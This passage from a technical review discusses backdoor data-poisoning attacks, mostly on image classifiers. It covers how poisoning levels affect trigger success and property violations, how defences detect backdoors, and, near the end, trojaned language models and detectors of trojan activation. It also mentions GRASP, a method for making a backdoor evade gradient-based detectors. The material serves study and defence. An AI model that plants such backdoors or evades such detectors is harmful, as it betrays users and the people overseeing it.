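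In the second term, $h$ is the chance that a clean image differs strongly from its class average in the direction of the trigger, and $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the loss function. When clean images do not vary in that direction, as with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, $h$ is zero and only the first term remains. Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that even an arbitrarily faint trigger can then succeed, given enough training data and a fixed poisoned share.

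They leave open whether an attack can still succeed if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives an image the most common label among the $k$ most similar training images. For the attack to succeed, enough of those $k$ images would need to be poisoned, however large the rest of the training set is.

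The theorems limit only the average error on triggered versions of images like those in the training set, so they give no limit for images of random pixels.

### Why more poisoned images may not remove the violations

Heavy poisoning does not guarantee a working attack. The attack failed in 12 of Pham and Sun's heavily poisoned networks. Longer training does not guarantee one either, and in the NPAQ study it often raised the attack's success rate on test images while lowering it over all triggered inputs.

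One reason is that poisoned images resemble the training images they came from. A poisoned digit is still mostly black, and 10,000 such digits contain hardly any information about what the model should do with a triggered image of random pixels. The model's output on such an image therefore depends on how it generalises.

The two-pixel model generalises in a way that favours the attacker, because the trigger always adds the same amount to the margin. A deep network doesn't have to work this way. Suppose the margin is instead

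$$m = w\max(0,\; x_1 - 1.25\,x_2) - 0.1.$$

Clean images have a margin of $-0.1$, as the dark ones did before. Triggered images with a completely black second pixel still have a margin of $w - 0.1$. But when $x_2$ is 0.8 or more, the ReLU unit outputs zero for triggered images, so their margin is $-0.1$ for every value of $w$. The violation share is 22.6% when $w = 3.1$, and it stays above 20% however large $w$ becomes.

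If the second pixel is black in every poisoned image, the poisoned images have exactly the same loss in both models for a given $w$. Neither the training loss nor a test set of similar images would then distinguish a model whose violations disappear from one in which a fifth of all triggered inputs remain violations. To make the trigger work on every possible input, an attacker would have to poison a much wider variety of images, including noise, instead of adding more digits.

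Sharma and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible for inputs that resemble the poisoned images, but less so for the rest of the input domain. Testing it would require training classifiers at several poisoning levels and estimating, for each classifier, the share of inputs that violate the property, with separate estimates for stamped digits and random pixels.

### Finding the backdoor instead of a violation

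Most research on detecting backdoors is about finding the poisoned images in a training set or recognising a backdoored model, not finding violations. Heavier poisoning can make the first two tasks easier while making violations rarer.

Heavier poisoning is easier to detect in the training data, partly because there are more poisoned images to find. Someone who looks at 50 random images from the MLCheck training sets has a 56% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image at the lower poisoning level and more than a 99.9% chance at the higher one. Counting labels would also reveal the attack at the higher level, because the 10,000 poisoned images increase the target class from about 6,000 images to about 16,000.

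Automatic methods give a more mixed picture. Wu and colleagues tested many of them on CIFAR-10 at all five poisoning levels and measured how well the trigger still worked afterwards:

- Methods that filter suspicious images out of the training data mostly did worse as poisoning increased, probably because more poisoned images slipped through.
- With methods that retrain a finished model on a small set of clean images, the trigger's remaining success first rose with the poisoned share and then fell sharply.
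- ABL, which picks out images whose loss differs from the rest early in training, selected 500 clean images and no poisoned ones at 5% poisoning in one example. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned.
- ANP, which removes neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor, removed 328 of them at 5% and 466 at 10% in another example.

Wu and colleagues conclude that heavy poisoning can make an attack easier to defend against, because it increases the difference between poisoned and clean images. But the ABL and ANP examples both come from attacks that poison only images from the target class. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at 10% poisoning every training image of the target class carries the trigger. The model then has no clean examples of that class, a much bigger change than going from 5% to 10% in an ordinary attack. The lack of clean examples may also explain why the network's accuracy on the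 clean images used for retraining dropped from 99% to 92% in a third example. The jump from 0 to 500 is therefore weak evidence about attacks that mislabel the poisoned images.

Reese and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect heavier poisoning to expose a backdoor. They measure how far the backdoored model's task is from the ordinary one, and treat a larger distance as easier to detect. The distance depends on how often triggered inputs occur in each task, on how much the outputs differ, and on the share of inputs for which the trigger works. If clean images never contain the trigger and the model learns exactly the distribution of its training set, their upper and lower limits coincide. With $b$ poisoned images for every clean one, the distance is

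$$d = \frac{b}{1+b},$$

which is simply the poisoned share.

Violations are also farther away when slightly altered triggers still work, and heavier poisoning seems to make such triggers more effective. Wu and colleagues moved a patch to a different position after training and found that the moved patch generally worked better at higher poisoning levels. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not in the bottom corners.

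The same tolerance helps methods that reconstruct an unknown trigger by following gradients. Reese and colleagues report that a trojaned model's outputs often change little near triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier to find. A wide region of inputs that all get the target label would thus help a defender find the backdoor, while making violations harder for a tester to find. Reese and colleagues also describe GRASP, which strengthens an attack by changing how the model behaves near triggered inputs, so that the attack gets past gradient-based detectors.

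The defender may not need the original trigger. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports high success rates for newly constructed triggers on poisoned image classifiers from the same US programme.

Trigger reconstruction methods from a team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on image classifiers in four rounds of the programme between June 2020 and February 2021. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. A team from Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. Each score combines all the models in a round, so it cannot be used to tell whether heavily poisoned models were easier to recognise.

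Reese and colleagues compared poisoning levels in language models. They trained linear detectors on the internal values of 40 trojaned models to recognise when an input had activated the trojan. Poisoning 2% of the data rather than 1% made almost no difference to the detector's score; the correlation between the two was $-0.01$ in one version of the experiment and 0.05 in the other. This range was too narrow to rule out an effect of much heavier poisoning, and image classifiers may behave differently. The trojan's success rate correlated much more strongly with the detector's score, at 0.79 and 0.82, but much of that came from where the target text appeared in the poisoned examples. The correlation was 0.48 among trojans trained to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, and $-0.20$ among those trained to produce it at a random later point.
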